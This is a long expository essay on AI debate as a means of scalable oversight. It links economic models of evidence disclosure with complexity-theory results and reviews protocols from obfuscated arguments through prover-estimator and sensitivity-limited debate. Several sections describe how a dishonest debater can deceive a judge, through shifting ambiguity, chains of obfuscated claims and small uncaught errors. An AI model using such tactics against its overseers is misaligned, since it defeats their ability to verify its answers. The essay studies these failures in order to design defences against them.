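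The lawyer's document "not $70,000" could not exist if the damage were $70,000, so it proves its point immediately. Disputing the last four numbers proves nothing by itself, because the opponent could have disputed them even if their sum were correct. The judge learns who is right only from the final check, so the false claim can be refuted only if it has a false part at every level of the tree, down to a leaf that she can check. Refutability depends on which documents happen to exist in the lawyers' case, but in the tree it follows from logic, provided that the judge can check the combining rule.

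Normality corresponds to letting the judge read the whole list. If she can read only one number, the evidence is not normal, because no single number proves that the sum is 37. The opponent makes up for this by choosing which number she reads. Without him, she could ask random questions, like the judge in Sher's model. If she chose a branch at random each time, she would reach the false number one time in eight in the example, and one time in a million for a list of a million numbers with one false entry. The opponent always leads her to the false number if he can work out where it is, but in a harder problem that may take too much computation.

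The nested range condition is harder to match. Complexity theorists require the judge to reach the right verdict, but not the winning party to tell the truth. They would probably accept the lender whose loans are right because some applicants lie. Researchers on AI debate want more, because they hope to train systems that argue honestly.

A judge who tolerates small errors can make honesty a losing strategy. Suppose she accepts any split whose parts come within 1 of the claimed sum. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, so a party can add an extra 1 at each step and defend a total of 44 when the true total is 37. His opponent has no step to dispute. As with the loan applicants, the judge accepts each small exaggeration, but she would never have accepted 44 in place of 37 directly. If she learned to subtract 7 from every claimed total, an honest party would have to exaggerate as well.

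### Words that change their meaning

In the debate over the sum, a claim such as "the last two numbers sum to 13" has only one meaning, but claims in ordinary language can have several, and a party may switch between them. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how this problem came up at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. In their experiments, people took the place of AI systems and debated physics questions. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

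Free-form debates did not achieve this reliably, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore questions, pretend not to understand them or change the subject. The researchers therefore introduced a tree-like structure. Each debater supports his position with two to four short claims, and the other raises objections. A new round then covers one disputed objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. To make the test harder, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

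The dishonest debaters then began to exploit ambiguity. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, a debater falsely claims that there are five primes up to 10. He can argue that there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, there are two, 5 and 7, but he has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, there is only one. He can say that he meant to include 5 when his opponent disputes the second count, and that he meant to exclude it when his opponent says that the groups overlap.

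In general, the dishonest debater argues for a false conclusion Y by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y. X can mean either X₁, which is true but does not imply Y, or X₂, which implies Y but is false. The argument has a false part under either meaning, but the opponent has to choose which part to attack before he knows which meaning the debater will pick. If the debater had to explain himself first, the opponent would know which part to attack. The judge cannot simply penalize ambiguity, because honest debaters also have to describe complicated ideas in a few words.

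Barnes and colleagues addressed this with *cross-examination*. A debater may question a copy of his opponent taken just after the opponent made an earlier statement. The copy does not know the rest of the debate, so it cannot adapt its answer to the objection that followed. The debater can quote the answer to the judge. Suppose he asks what "between 5 and 10" means. If the copy says the range excludes 5, he attacks the count. If the copy says the range includes 5, he attacks the way the groups combine. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.

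Cross-examination works for much the same reason as the private questions in a refereed game. The copies of a party have to give consistent answers without knowing which part of his argument the opponent will attack. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, and the judge needs to read only the answers that a debater quotes.

Cross-examination can also help when a claim is too long to state in full, such as the halfway result of a long calculation. A dishonest party can describe that result vaguely. Some exact versions might fit the first half of the calculation and others the second, but none would fit both, so the opponent would not know which half to attack. With cross-examination, he can ask a copy of the party from the start of the debate for any single digit of the result. If the copies answer consistently, they commit the party to one exact version, and the opponent can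 find the half that contains the error. Barnes and colleagues report that, in theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, and refer to a separate proof.

Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues designed substitutes. In one, the debaters return to an earlier round and replay the debate if one of them answers a question in a way the other did not expect. In another, which they had not tested, each debater has a partner outside the room who hears only the earlier part of the debate and answers the same question.

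Barnes and colleagues said that cross-examination seemed to help in their physics debates, but they gave examples rather than a success rate. They also worried that AI systems trained this way might not settle on a stable strategy, because a party's copies must all give the same answers while the party may want to be unpredictable to an opponent that is a copy of the same system. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams whose players are all copies of one another. Teammates must make the same move, but neither team can plan in secret.

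## Parties who know the truth and parties who must compute it

The lawyer who disproves an inflated claim for damages already has the right document, and the opponent in the debate over the sum can add up any part of the list. Economists build this ability to produce evidence into the definition of a type. Ben-Porath and colleagues assume that a party knows her type, and since the type determines M(t), the set of messages available to her, she has all of those messages from the start. In such a model, a party who could prove that 8,051 is composite already knows that 83 is a factor.

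In complexity theory, the nearest equivalent to a party who knows the truth is a party with unlimited computing power, who can find any witness that exists. Neither literature makes this comparison. Economists have since studied parties who may lack evidence or have to pay for it, and complexity theorists have studied parties with limited computing time.

### A party who may have nothing to show

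In the unraveling example, productivity is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, every worker can prove hers, and a worker who stays silent earns 1. In 1985 the accounting researcher Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that everyone has proof. In his model, some types can prove their value, while others have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none.

Suppose that half the workers at each level hold a certificate of their productivity. If everyone stayed silent, the employer would pay the average, 2, so certified workers with productivity 3 would show their certificates. The average productivity of the rest would then be 1.8, so certified workers with productivity 2 would show theirs too. That would leave everyone with productivity 1 and the uncertified workers with productivity 2 and 3, whose average is (1 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4, or 1.75. A certified worker with productivity 1 would be paid less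 after showing the certificate, so the unraveling stops there.

In general, the payment for silence, v*, solves

v* = E[v(t) | t has no evidence or v(t) ≤ v*],

where v(t) is the value of type t and E is the expected value. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that this equation always has exactly one solution. It depends heavily on how common evidence is. If 90 percent of the workers held certificates, silence would earn 1.25, and if all of them did, it would earn 1, as in the original example.

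Uncertified workers with productivity 3 lose the most, since they receive 1.75. They would do better if they could prove they have no certificate, because the employer would then pay 2 to every worker with such proof. He would also know that anyone else who stayed silent was hiding a certificate.

If one type has no evidence, many others can stay silent too. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, there are 1,000 types with values from 1 to 1,000. Only type 1,000 has no evidence, and it is twice as likely as each of the others. Types 1 to 61 also stay silent, because the average value of the silent types, about 61.8, is higher than their own.

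Silence can also become more damaging over time. In a model by Hyun Song Shin (2003), a firm's manager may learn at any date whether a project has succeeded, and he discloses only successes. Suppose success and failure are equally likely at the start, and each month he has an even chance of receiving proof of the outcome. Investors put the probability of success at 1/3 after one silent month, 1/5 after two and 1/9 after three. A success announced late therefore raises the share price more than an early one. If the law required him to disclose everything he learned, investors would learn nothing from his silence and the probability would stay at 1/2.

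### A party who has to pay for evidence

In Dye's model, workers get certificates by chance. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) study a party who initially knows no more than the judge and chooses what to learn. Finer information costs more, and the party must also pay a fee to have a finding certified.

Suppose a seller owns an asset worth between $0 and $100,000, with all values equally likely. A buyer pays what she expects it to be worth, and certification costs $10,000. If the buyer can see which tests the seller runs, he runs none and sells for $50,000. Tests cannot raise the average price, because higher prices after good results are offset by lower prices after bad results or silence.

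If the buyer cannot see the tests, this outcome breaks down when testing is cheap. Suppose she expects no tests and pays $50,000. The seller can secretly test whether the asset is worth more than $60,000. If it is, which happens 40% of the time, he shows her the result and sells for $80,000, the average value of such an asset, leaving him $70,000 after the fee. Otherwise he says nothing and sells for $50,000. The buyer anticipates this, so she pays less when he says nothing.

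When testing costs almost nothing, the seller checks only whether the asset is worth more than $20,000. If it passes, he has the result certified and sells for $60,000, and if it fails, he sells for $10,000. A finer test would cost him more without raising the average price of certified assets. He averages $42,000 after fees, which is less than the $50,000 he would get if he could convince the buyer that he had not tested.

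Whitmeyer and Zhang measure the buyer's loss by the square of her error. In this example, the pass-fail test reduces her average loss by only about half. A seller who knew the exact value would reduce her loss by more than 99 percent, because he would certify the exact value of every asset above $20,000. Assuming that a party knows its type is therefore a poor approximation even when learning the type costs very little.

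The certification fee also helps the buyer. If certification were free, the seller would certify any result better than the buyer's guess about uncertified assets. Uncertified assets would then be worth less than she guessed, so she would keep lowering her guess until she treated them as worthless. The seller would have to certify whatever he had. Testing could then no longer raise his average price, so he would certify that he had learned nothing.

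A judge can also get more effort by choosing a party who disagrees with her. In a model by Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik (2009), which Ben-Porath and colleagues describe, an adviser looks for evidence about an uncertain quantity. If his initial estimate differs from the judge's, he expects the evidence to bring her closer to his view, so he searches harder, but he also hides more of what he finds. Debate relies on a similar incentive, but an opponent who is willing to search may still be unable to find what he is looking for.

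### Finding a persuasive selection of facts

A party can have all the relevant facts and still not know which ones to show. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, describes a party who holds a set of true facts and wants the judge to believe a claim E with probability at least p. Each fact rules out some possibilities, and the judge updates correctly on the facts she sees. The question is whether some selection R of the facts satisfies

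π(E | R) ≥ p,

where π(E | R) is the probability of E given R.

Choosing which facts to present is difficult because what one fact implies can depend on the others. Suppose a court considers five equally likely accounts of a crime. The defendant is innocent in accounts a, b and c, and guilty in g₁ and g₂. One fact rules out a, b and g₁, which lowers the probability of innocence from 60 to 50 percent. A second fact rules out a, b and g₂, which also lowers it to 50 percent. Together they leave only c, which proves that he is innocent. A defense lawyer who judged each fact separately would discard both. With 30 facts, there are more than a billion possible selections.

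Wojtowicz claims that this problem is NP-complete. If so, a good selection is easy to check, but no fast method can find one in every case unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly. He uses this to explain why legal work and public relations need so much skilled labor, and why people accept other people's interpretations of public information. They can check an interpretation, but they would not have found it themselves.

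His proof contains an error. Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, points out that it uses a threshold of p = 1, and that this case is easy. An extra true fact can only rule out more possibilities, so if any selection of facts makes the claim certain, showing every fact does too. The party therefore only has to try showing them all.

Grastien then gives a new proof that the general problem is hard, using thresholds below 1. In his construction, each fact rules out some unfavorable possibilities and some favorable ones. One more unfavorable possibility is consistent with every fact, so the claim can never become certain. To reach the threshold, the party must rule out all the other unfavorable possibilities without ruling out any of them twice, because each repetition needlessly rules out favorable ones. Choosing sets that cover every element exactly once is an NP-complete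 problem.

Some persuasion is still easy. If the facts are independent measurements and the party wants the judge to believe that the average is high, he can show the highest ones. The used-car seller's task was just as easy, because his best strategy was to show his strongest facts.

Computing limits also affect how the judge can interpret silence, because a party who shows nothing may just not have found the persuasive selection of evidence. The judge is then like Dye's employer, who cannot tell a worker with nothing to show from one who is hiding something. This comparison, too, comes from neither literature.

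### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the debate over the sum, the opponent adds up both halves of the list and disputes the one that is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters in their physics experiments could often construct arguments that the opponent could not dispute in this way. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is false, but neither knows where the fatal error is. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

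Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests show that it is composite, but nobody is known to have found the primes. Suppose a dishonest party claims that it is prime. Since every composite number has a prime factor no greater than its square root, a slightly tidied version of his argument has two steps:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
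- RSA-2048 has no prime factor from X up to its square root.

He chooses X so that, as far as anybody can tell, the smaller prime is equally likely to be on either side of it. Exactly one of the two claims is false, but the opponent has to guess which. If the opponent could always tell, he could find the prime in about 1,000 steps by repeatedly halving the range.

The dishonest party can then split the disputed range in the same way. After 20 splits, the opponent has only about a one-in-a-million chance of still disputing a false claim. Otherwise, he is disputing a true claim and loses the debate.

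The opponent can run a fast test that shows RSA-2048 is composite and prove that the test is reliable, for example by proving a lemma and then showing that it implies the result. But the dishonest party can reply that one of these steps must be wrong and claim not to know which. The judge then has two long arguments, and each party says the other's contains a hidden error. Every step she checks in the true argument will be correct, and so will almost every step she checks in the false one.

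Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat a real debate. The honest party could explain that an error in a short proof would probably be easy to find and a factor of RSA-2048 would not, so failing to find an error is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. Their physics questions worried them more, because as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all of them that a judge could not distinguish from honest ones. Honest arguments could be just as long and fragile. In two partly written examples, the trees already had 20 to 30 claims or more, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a leaf to decide correctly.

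They also give a general recipe in formal logic. Let F be a false claim and A a statement that nobody can settle and that seems equally likely to be true or false. The dishonest party claims that

1. A is true, and
2. A implies F.

If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second is false, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. Exactly one claim is false, and the opponent would have to settle A to find out which. The party can then defend either claim, which we can call G, by choosing a new unsettled statement B and claiming that B implies G and that "B implies G" implies G. If G is true, both new claims are true, and if G is false, exactly one of them is true. After ten rounds in which every claim is split, the argument has 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

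Expecting an opponent to find the flaw in a false claim assumes that the flaw exists and that he can find it with a feasible amount of computation. Logic guarantees only that the flaw exists. In economic terms, the evidence satisfies refutability because some message would disprove the false claim. An economist would include that message in M(t), the opponent's set of available messages, but the opponent cannot send it until he finds it.

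Wojtowicz's problem also separates finding from checking, but a different party has to search. In his model the persuader searches, so computational hardness makes persuasion more difficult. With obfuscated arguments, the persuader can construct his case quickly and his critic has to search, so hardness helps a liar. Wojtowicz's persuader also reports only true facts and has no opponent. NP-hardness means only that some cases are hard, and a given persuader in his model may never meet one, whereas a dishonest debater can deliberately choose one.

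Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate is much less powerful when the honest party's computing time is limited. With polynomial-time parties, the judge can essentially trust only answers to questions in *MA*, the class of questions whose yes answers have a short written proof that she can check with the help of random choices. Many well-founded judgments may fall outside *MA*. An expert can be rightly 90 percent confident because of long experience, yet unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

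### Writing out the whole computation

If an argument is short enough for a party to write out in full, the opponent can check all of it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023; revised 2024) builds debate protocols around this idea. The protocols are *doubly efficient* because both the judge and the honest party need only limited computing time, even if the dishonest party has unlimited computing power.

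The question comes with a set of instructions that would settle it in T steps, and some steps may call for a person's judgment. For example, an AI system might have to check every clause of a long contract. The parties predict how people would answer, whereas the judge can ask real people, whose time is scarce. In the simplest version, people always give the same answer to the same question, and the debate has three steps:

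1. The yes-party follows the instructions and writes down the result of every step.
2. The no-party names one result that he says is wrong, together with the earlier results that it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those results and repeats that one step, asking a person if necessary. She rules for the yes-party if the result is right and for the no-party if it is wrong.

If the correct answer is yes, the honest yes-party's record contains no mistakes, so no challenge can succeed. If the correct answer is no, a record that ends in yes must contain a mistake. The honest no-party finds it by carrying out the instructions himself and comparing the two records. At the first step where they differ, all the earlier steps match, so the yes-party's result does not follow from them. Finding the mistake this way requires no guessing and takes about as much work as answering the question.

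For a calculation of T steps, each honest party needs time proportional to T log T. The judge needs time proportional to l log T, where l is the length of a question to a person, and the number of questions she asks people does not grow with T. The contractor's calculation has a million steps, so log T is about 20 and the honest party does perhaps 20 times the work of the original calculation, while the judge checks a single step. She never reads the full record. The rules let her look up selected entries and let the parties question separate copies of each other, as in the cross-examination that Barnes and colleagues describe.

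Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyze the halving procedure without cross-examination. The judge still asks people only a fixed number of questions, but the time she needs now depends on how much memory the calculation uses, because she must read a complete intermediate result in each round.

The claim that RSA-2048 is prime would fail under these rules. The dishonest party would need more than 10³⁰⁰ entries to write out a complete search for factors. If he used a fast test instead, his opponent could repeat it and find the first false entry.

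Competition matters here because the best-known single-party protocols rely on arithmetization, which cannot handle human judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about single-party proofs are false in general for computations that consult an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for kinds of oracle computation that a single party can still prove efficiently.

### When people give different answers

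People often disagree about the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this by choosing a person at random for each judgment. Two honest parties who follow the same instructions may then get different records, so a difference between records no longer shows that someone made a mistake.

In the revised protocol, the yes-party states at each step the probability that the result is 1 rather than 0. The two parties then choose the result together. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, and the result is 1 if the remainder is no greater than the stated probability. For example, if the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the remainder is 0.3, so with a stated probability of 0.75 the result is 1. The remainder is random as long as at least one of the numbers is, so neither party can control the result.

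The no-party can stop the debate at any step if he thinks the stated probability is wrong. The judge then puts that one question to many people and rules against the yes-party if their answers differ too much from the stated probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The yes-party leaves out one study and states that 3/4 of people would see a clear flaw in its method. If the no-party objects, the judge asks people about that study, and the yes-party wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

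If the yes-party changes every probability by one part in a million, nobody will notice, but over a million steps these errors could add up to a different conclusion. The theorem therefore covers only instructions that are not too sensitive to such errors. Instructions are *K-Lipschitz* if changing the probability of each human answer by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by less than K × δ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a survey, where a small error in a few people's answers barely affects the average, but changing one answer changes whether the number of yes answers is odd or even.

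The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K² and does not depend on T if K is fixed. If K is about the square root of T, the protocol saves her nothing. Even with K = 1, the formula in the 2024 paper gives about 20 million answers to the disputed question, because the judge rejects a probability that differs from her estimate by 1/600 or more. The paper also links to a computer-checked version of the proof that uses different constants, and the theorem is about how the number of answers grows. In one debate, the honest party can ensure that the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, so she would have to repeat the debate to be confident.

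### Which questions this covers

These results cover every question that a polynomial-time procedure can settle using human judgments, provided the procedure is not too sensitive to them when they are random. They also cover questions with a witness that such a procedure can check. For example, a party might propose a plan and justify it step by step. The judge needs to check only a disputed step, even if a full review would take people a very long time.

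The running time in this second case includes only the honest party's work after he has the witness. The theorem therefore assumes, as economists do, that a party who could prove his claim already has the proof. The no-party does not need to be given a witness, because he can check any witness his opponent offers for a false claim and find a step that fails.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues name several limits. They assume the parties can predict human judgments very accurately, and ask whether approximate predictions would be enough. They also leave open what happens when human judgments are wrong on some questions. The most important limit for obfuscated arguments is that the parties must be able to write out the full reasoning in steps that people could check.

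*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, explains that a version of an AI system's computation that people can check may be only polynomially longer than the original and still be far too long to write. If its length were the square of the original, a computation of a million steps would become one of a trillion. The parties would then have to split the question into smaller ones and follow a single path through them, which brings back the problem of locating the error. Later protocols try to reduce this problem by requiring arguments that remain correct when a few of their steps are wrong.

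## Arguments that survive a few wrong steps

An obfuscated argument is hard to refute because one false sub-claim among thousands can make its conclusion false, and the opponent has to find it. Other arguments depend less on each of their parts. Suppose a party claims that most of the 600 published studies of a teaching method found that it works, and lists 400 that he says did. If the claim is false, at most 300 studies found that it works, so at least 100 of the entries on his list are wrong. An opponent who doesn't know where the errors are can check one entry at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error.

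If the party instead lists 50 studies out of 99, a single wrong entry makes the claim false, and a random check may have only a one-in-50 chance of finding it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses a similar pair of cases to explain its central rule that a party loses if his argument depends too heavily on individual sub-claims. The rule makes sense when people judge the sub-claims, because people make mistakes. An earlier protocol also favored arguments without this weakness, but by a different method.

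### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the two parties different jobs. The *prover* answers the question and breaks her claim into sub-claims, and the *estimator* only estimates the probability that each claim is true. In earlier protocols, the opponent had to choose which sub-claim to dispute, and obfuscated arguments make that choice impossible to get right. Here the prover chooses, and she tries to pick a sub-claim whose estimate is wrong.

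The prover begins by answering yes or no, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into q sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each sub-claim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
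4. A trusted random draw makes each sub-claim true or false with those probabilities. The combining rule turns the results into a verdict on the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
5. If the prover said "too low", she receives the verdict minus the estimator's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for that round. If she said "too high", she receives the negative of this amount. If she said "about right", she receives nothing. The estimator loses whatever she gains.
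6. The prover picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim.

In the last round, a person judges the current claim, and that judgment replaces the random verdict. The prover therefore gains when the estimator contradicts himself, or when a person contradicts him, in the direction she predicted. She also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw that uses the estimator's first probability matches her answer.

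The stakes rise from round to round because a dishonest estimator can replace one large error with several smaller ones. Suppose a claim is true if at least two of three studies are sound, and in fact all three are. The estimator gives the claim a 40 percent chance of being true, which is 60 points too low. He can then give each study a 60 percent chance of being sound, which is only 40 points too low, if he also says that the studies would fail only in pairs. These estimates are consistent with his 40 percent, so on average the prover gains nothing in that round.

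She then picks any study and says that 60 percent is too low. A person judges the study to be sound, so the estimator is wrong by 40 points. If the stake has risen by a factor of 1.5, his penalty is the same as it would have been for a 60-point error in the previous round. In general, if an error can shrink by at most a factor ρ per round and the stakes grow by the same factor, the estimator gains nothing by delaying when he is caught.

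To handle an obfuscated argument, the estimator only has to report his uncertainty accurately. For example, a prover might argue that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no prime factor on either side of X. The estimator gives each of the two sub-claims a 50 percent chance and adds that exactly one is true, which correctly implies a probability of 0 for the main claim. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can only guess whether 50 percent is too high or too low for the sub-claim she picks, and on average she gains nothing.

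### What the guarantee covers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the prover has a suitable argument and knows whether each of its sub-claims is true, honesty earns her at least a certain average payoff whatever the estimator does. They also prove that if she sometimes lies, some estimator can hold her average payoff to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. For example, a prover who is right 60 percent of the time gets at most about 60 percent of what an honest one gets. Her best strategy is therefore to answer almost every question correctly, provided that nearly all the questions have suitable arguments.

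This is a Stackelberg guarantee, because the estimator who limits her payoff depends on her strategy. It also holds only on average over many questions. The judge cannot reliably tell from the payoffs on any single question which party is right.

The proof starts with an estimator that treats all possible answers as equally likely. It then repeatedly finds a test, built from the prover's strategy, that distinguishes the estimates from the truth, and adjusts the estimates to defeat that test. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test works, so the prover cannot tell where the estimates are wrong. Each adjustment uses the true answers, so nobody could carry out this procedure on questions that are too hard to answer. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists and needs only moderately more computation than the prover, but training would have to find it another way. The estimator's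 size also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a round, so that number has to stay small.

The theory is recent, and the main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error, according to a footnote in the corrected version of July 2026.

### When an argument is stable

A suitable argument is *stable*. In the corrected analysis, this means that if each sub-claim's probability of being true is off by at most ε, the main claim's probability is off by at most ρε. The example with three studies has ρ = 1.5, while a proof with 1,000 steps that must all be correct has ρ = 1,000. An estimator could say that such a proof is certainly wrong while giving each step a 99.9 percent chance of being right, and an honest prover could show an error of only 0.1 percentage points on any step.

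The prover needs a stable argument to win with a true claim, so a debate may reject a true answer if no such argument exists. The estimator can defeat a false claim without stability, so the debate still will not reward a false answer on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability matters for the protocol's usefulness but not for its safety.

The original condition was stricter. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) write in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post summarizing the work, that someone who gives each sub-claim a 90 percent chance should give the main claim about 95 percent. In a comment on the post, Beth Barnes, who had worked on the physics debates at OpenAI, objected that this rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in her original account of obfuscated arguments, or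 that it should much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. But she thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have found more stable arguments if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed with her comment.

The corrected condition allows ρ to be greater than 1, so her objection becomes one about how much training is needed. An honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1) of the final stake, where d is the number of times the argument splits. With ρ = 4 and three splits, this is 1/256. The larger ρ is, the more debates training needs to tell an honest prover from a dishonest one.

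Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show how to make a fragile argument stable. If each human judgment in it can be based on enough independent pieces of evidence, the prover can replace the judgment with a majority vote among them. But the protocol cannot check that the evidence is independent. If twelve studies all used the same faulty survey, the majority would be wrong, and the debate would settle on a false answer. Safety therefore depends on the evidence being independent, though it does not depend on the argument being stable.

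The guarantee also assumes that the parties have similar abilities. A reader of the post asked what would happen if the prover knew where a flaw was and the estimator did not. Irving replied that the theory models both parties as drawing on the same set of heuristics, and that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator could not defend against.

### Measuring how fragile an argument is

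The number ρ has a precise counterpart in *query complexity*, the study of how many bits of an input an algorithm must read. Let z be the list of a party's answers to his sub-claims, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and let f be the combining rule. A *sensitive block* is a set B of answers such that reversing all of them changes f(z). In the example with 600 studies, any 100 entries on the party's list of 400 form a sensitive block.

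The *fractional block sensitivity* of f at z is the solution to a linear program that gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B:

maximize the sum of w_B over all sensitive blocks B,

subject to w_B ≥ 0, and for each answer i, the weights of the blocks that contain i add up to at most 1.

If every weight were 0 or 1, the program would find the largest number of non-overlapping sensitive blocks, which are groups of errors that could each overturn the verdict. The 400 listed studies divide into four such blocks of 100, so the value is at least 4. Weights between 0 and 1 allow blocks to overlap. Suppose the verdict requires a majority of three sub-claims and the party says all three are true. Any two sub-claims then form a sensitive block. Only one pair fits without overlap, but all three pairs can have a weight of 1/2, which gives a value of 1.5.

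Every linear program has a *dual*, a minimization problem with the same solution. Here the dual gives each answer i a weight tᵢ:

minimize t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q,

subject to tᵢ ≥ 0, and for each sensitive block B, the weights of the answers in B add up to at least 1.

For the 400 studies, a weight of 1/100 on each listed study satisfies the conditions, because every sensitive block contains at least 100 listed studies. The weights total 4, so the dual gives at most 4. The first program gives at least 4, so the value is exactly 4.

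The opponent can also use the dual's weights to choose which answer to check, picking each with probability proportional to its weight. If the party's claim is false, the party's wrong answers form a sensitive block, so their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ. The opponent therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

| What the party says | Fewest wrong answers that overturn it | Sensitivity | Chance of picking a wrong answer |
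|---|---|---|---|
| 400 of 600 studies agree, and a majority is enough | 100 | 4 | At least 1/4 |
| 50 of 99 studies agree, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | At least 1/50 |
| All 3 sub-claims are true, and two are enough | 2 | 1.5 | At least 2/3 |
| All 1,000 steps of a proof are correct, and all are needed | 1 | 1,000 | At least 1/1,000 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an argument is stable with parameter ρ exactly when its fractional block sensitivity, measured at the correct answers, is at most ρ.

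### A debate with a limit on sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October 2026, builds a simpler protocol on this measure. The parties agree in advance on a combining rule, a number of rounds d and a limit ρ. The party answers the main question, and each round has three steps:

1. The party breaks the current claim into q sub-claims and says whether each is true. If his answers do not lead to his claim under the combining rule, he loses.
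2. The opponent solves the dual program. If the sensitivity is above ρ, the party loses.
3. Otherwise, the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, using the weights from the dual, and it becomes the current claim.

After d rounds, a person judges the remaining claim, and the party wins if the person agrees with his answer.

An honest party always wins if he has an argument within the limit and knows the answers. If a party's main claim is false, the opponent has at least a 1/ρ chance in each round of moving from one false answer to another. The final answer is therefore false, and the party loses, with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

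Suppose each claim rests on q = 600 sub-claims, the sensitivity limit ρ is 4, and there are d = 3 rounds. A single debate then catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64. Since an honest party never loses, one loss exposes a dishonest party, and 300 debates would produce such a loss more than 99 percent of the time. Checking the whole tree would mean judging 216 million claims. In general, the parties need about ρᵈ debates, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the size of the question, while the whole tree has qᵈ claims at the bottom.

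An argument in which every sub-claim has to be true has a sensitivity of q, so the method saves nothing. The argument about RSA-2048 splits each claim in two at each step and has a sensitivity of only 2, which is within the limit. But after 20 splits, catching the lie would take about a million debates, as many as there are claims at the bottom.

The honest party in this protocol writes less than the full record that doubly-efficient debate requires. With three rounds of 600 sub-claims, he states 1,800 answers. He still has to be able to work out all of them, which is harder than defending only the ones his opponent chooses.

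The opponent needs only to understand how the sub-claims support the claim, solve the dual program and choose at random. He needs no knowledge of the subject, so his method works even if the party is much more capable than he is. The method also stays the same whatever the party does, and the guarantee holds for every question separately. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* therefore describes honest play as a dominant strategy for both sides and argues that this should make training more stable than a Stackelberg guarantee would, though it reports no training experiments. The opponent's method is dominant only in the sense that, with enough repetition, it almost certainly defeats any false claim. In a single debate, an opponent who knew which answer was wrong would do better by picking it directly.

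### Why the cost cannot be lower

No protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as an oracle. Suppose that each claim in the three-level tree rests on 600 sub-claims, of which 400 are true. The human judgments at the bottom then include 64 separate groups, each of which would overturn the main claim if all its judgments were reversed. Someone who asks people only 20 questions misses at least 44 of these groups. Reversing all the judgments in one of the missed groups would change the correct verdict but none of the answers that person heard.

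*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* turns this argument into a theorem. If every split in an argument with d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then reaching the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever people's judgments turn out to be, takes at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions. For ρ = 4, three levels and a 10 percent chance of error, this means at least 52 questions. The theorem assumes that all the questions at the bottom are different. The bound includes questions asked by an honest opponent as well as by the judge, so it does not conflict with doubly-efficient debate, where the parties predict most of the answers.

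A better protocol would have to use something this model leaves out. Arithmetization, for example, would require a judge who could "read the code" of human judgment. The paper considers that implausible and suggests looking instead for protocols that use the opponent's ability to solve the same problems as the party, which random checking ignores.

### One party instead of two

The judge might not need an opponent who only makes random checks. *How to Avoid Debate* develops single-party proofs for computations that consult an oracle, partly because debate relies on two equally capable systems, at least one of them honest. The paper cites a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that such proofs cannot cover every computation. The reason is again fragility, since the judge has to check every oracle answer if the result depends on all of them being right.

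The first of the paper's two alternatives assumes that the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. In the most efficient version, the party carries out the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. He sends the judge a short code computed from the list, which stops him from changing any entry later. He then sends a short cryptographic proof that the list leads to his result. The judge picks entries at random, has the party reveal them, and puts those questions to real people.

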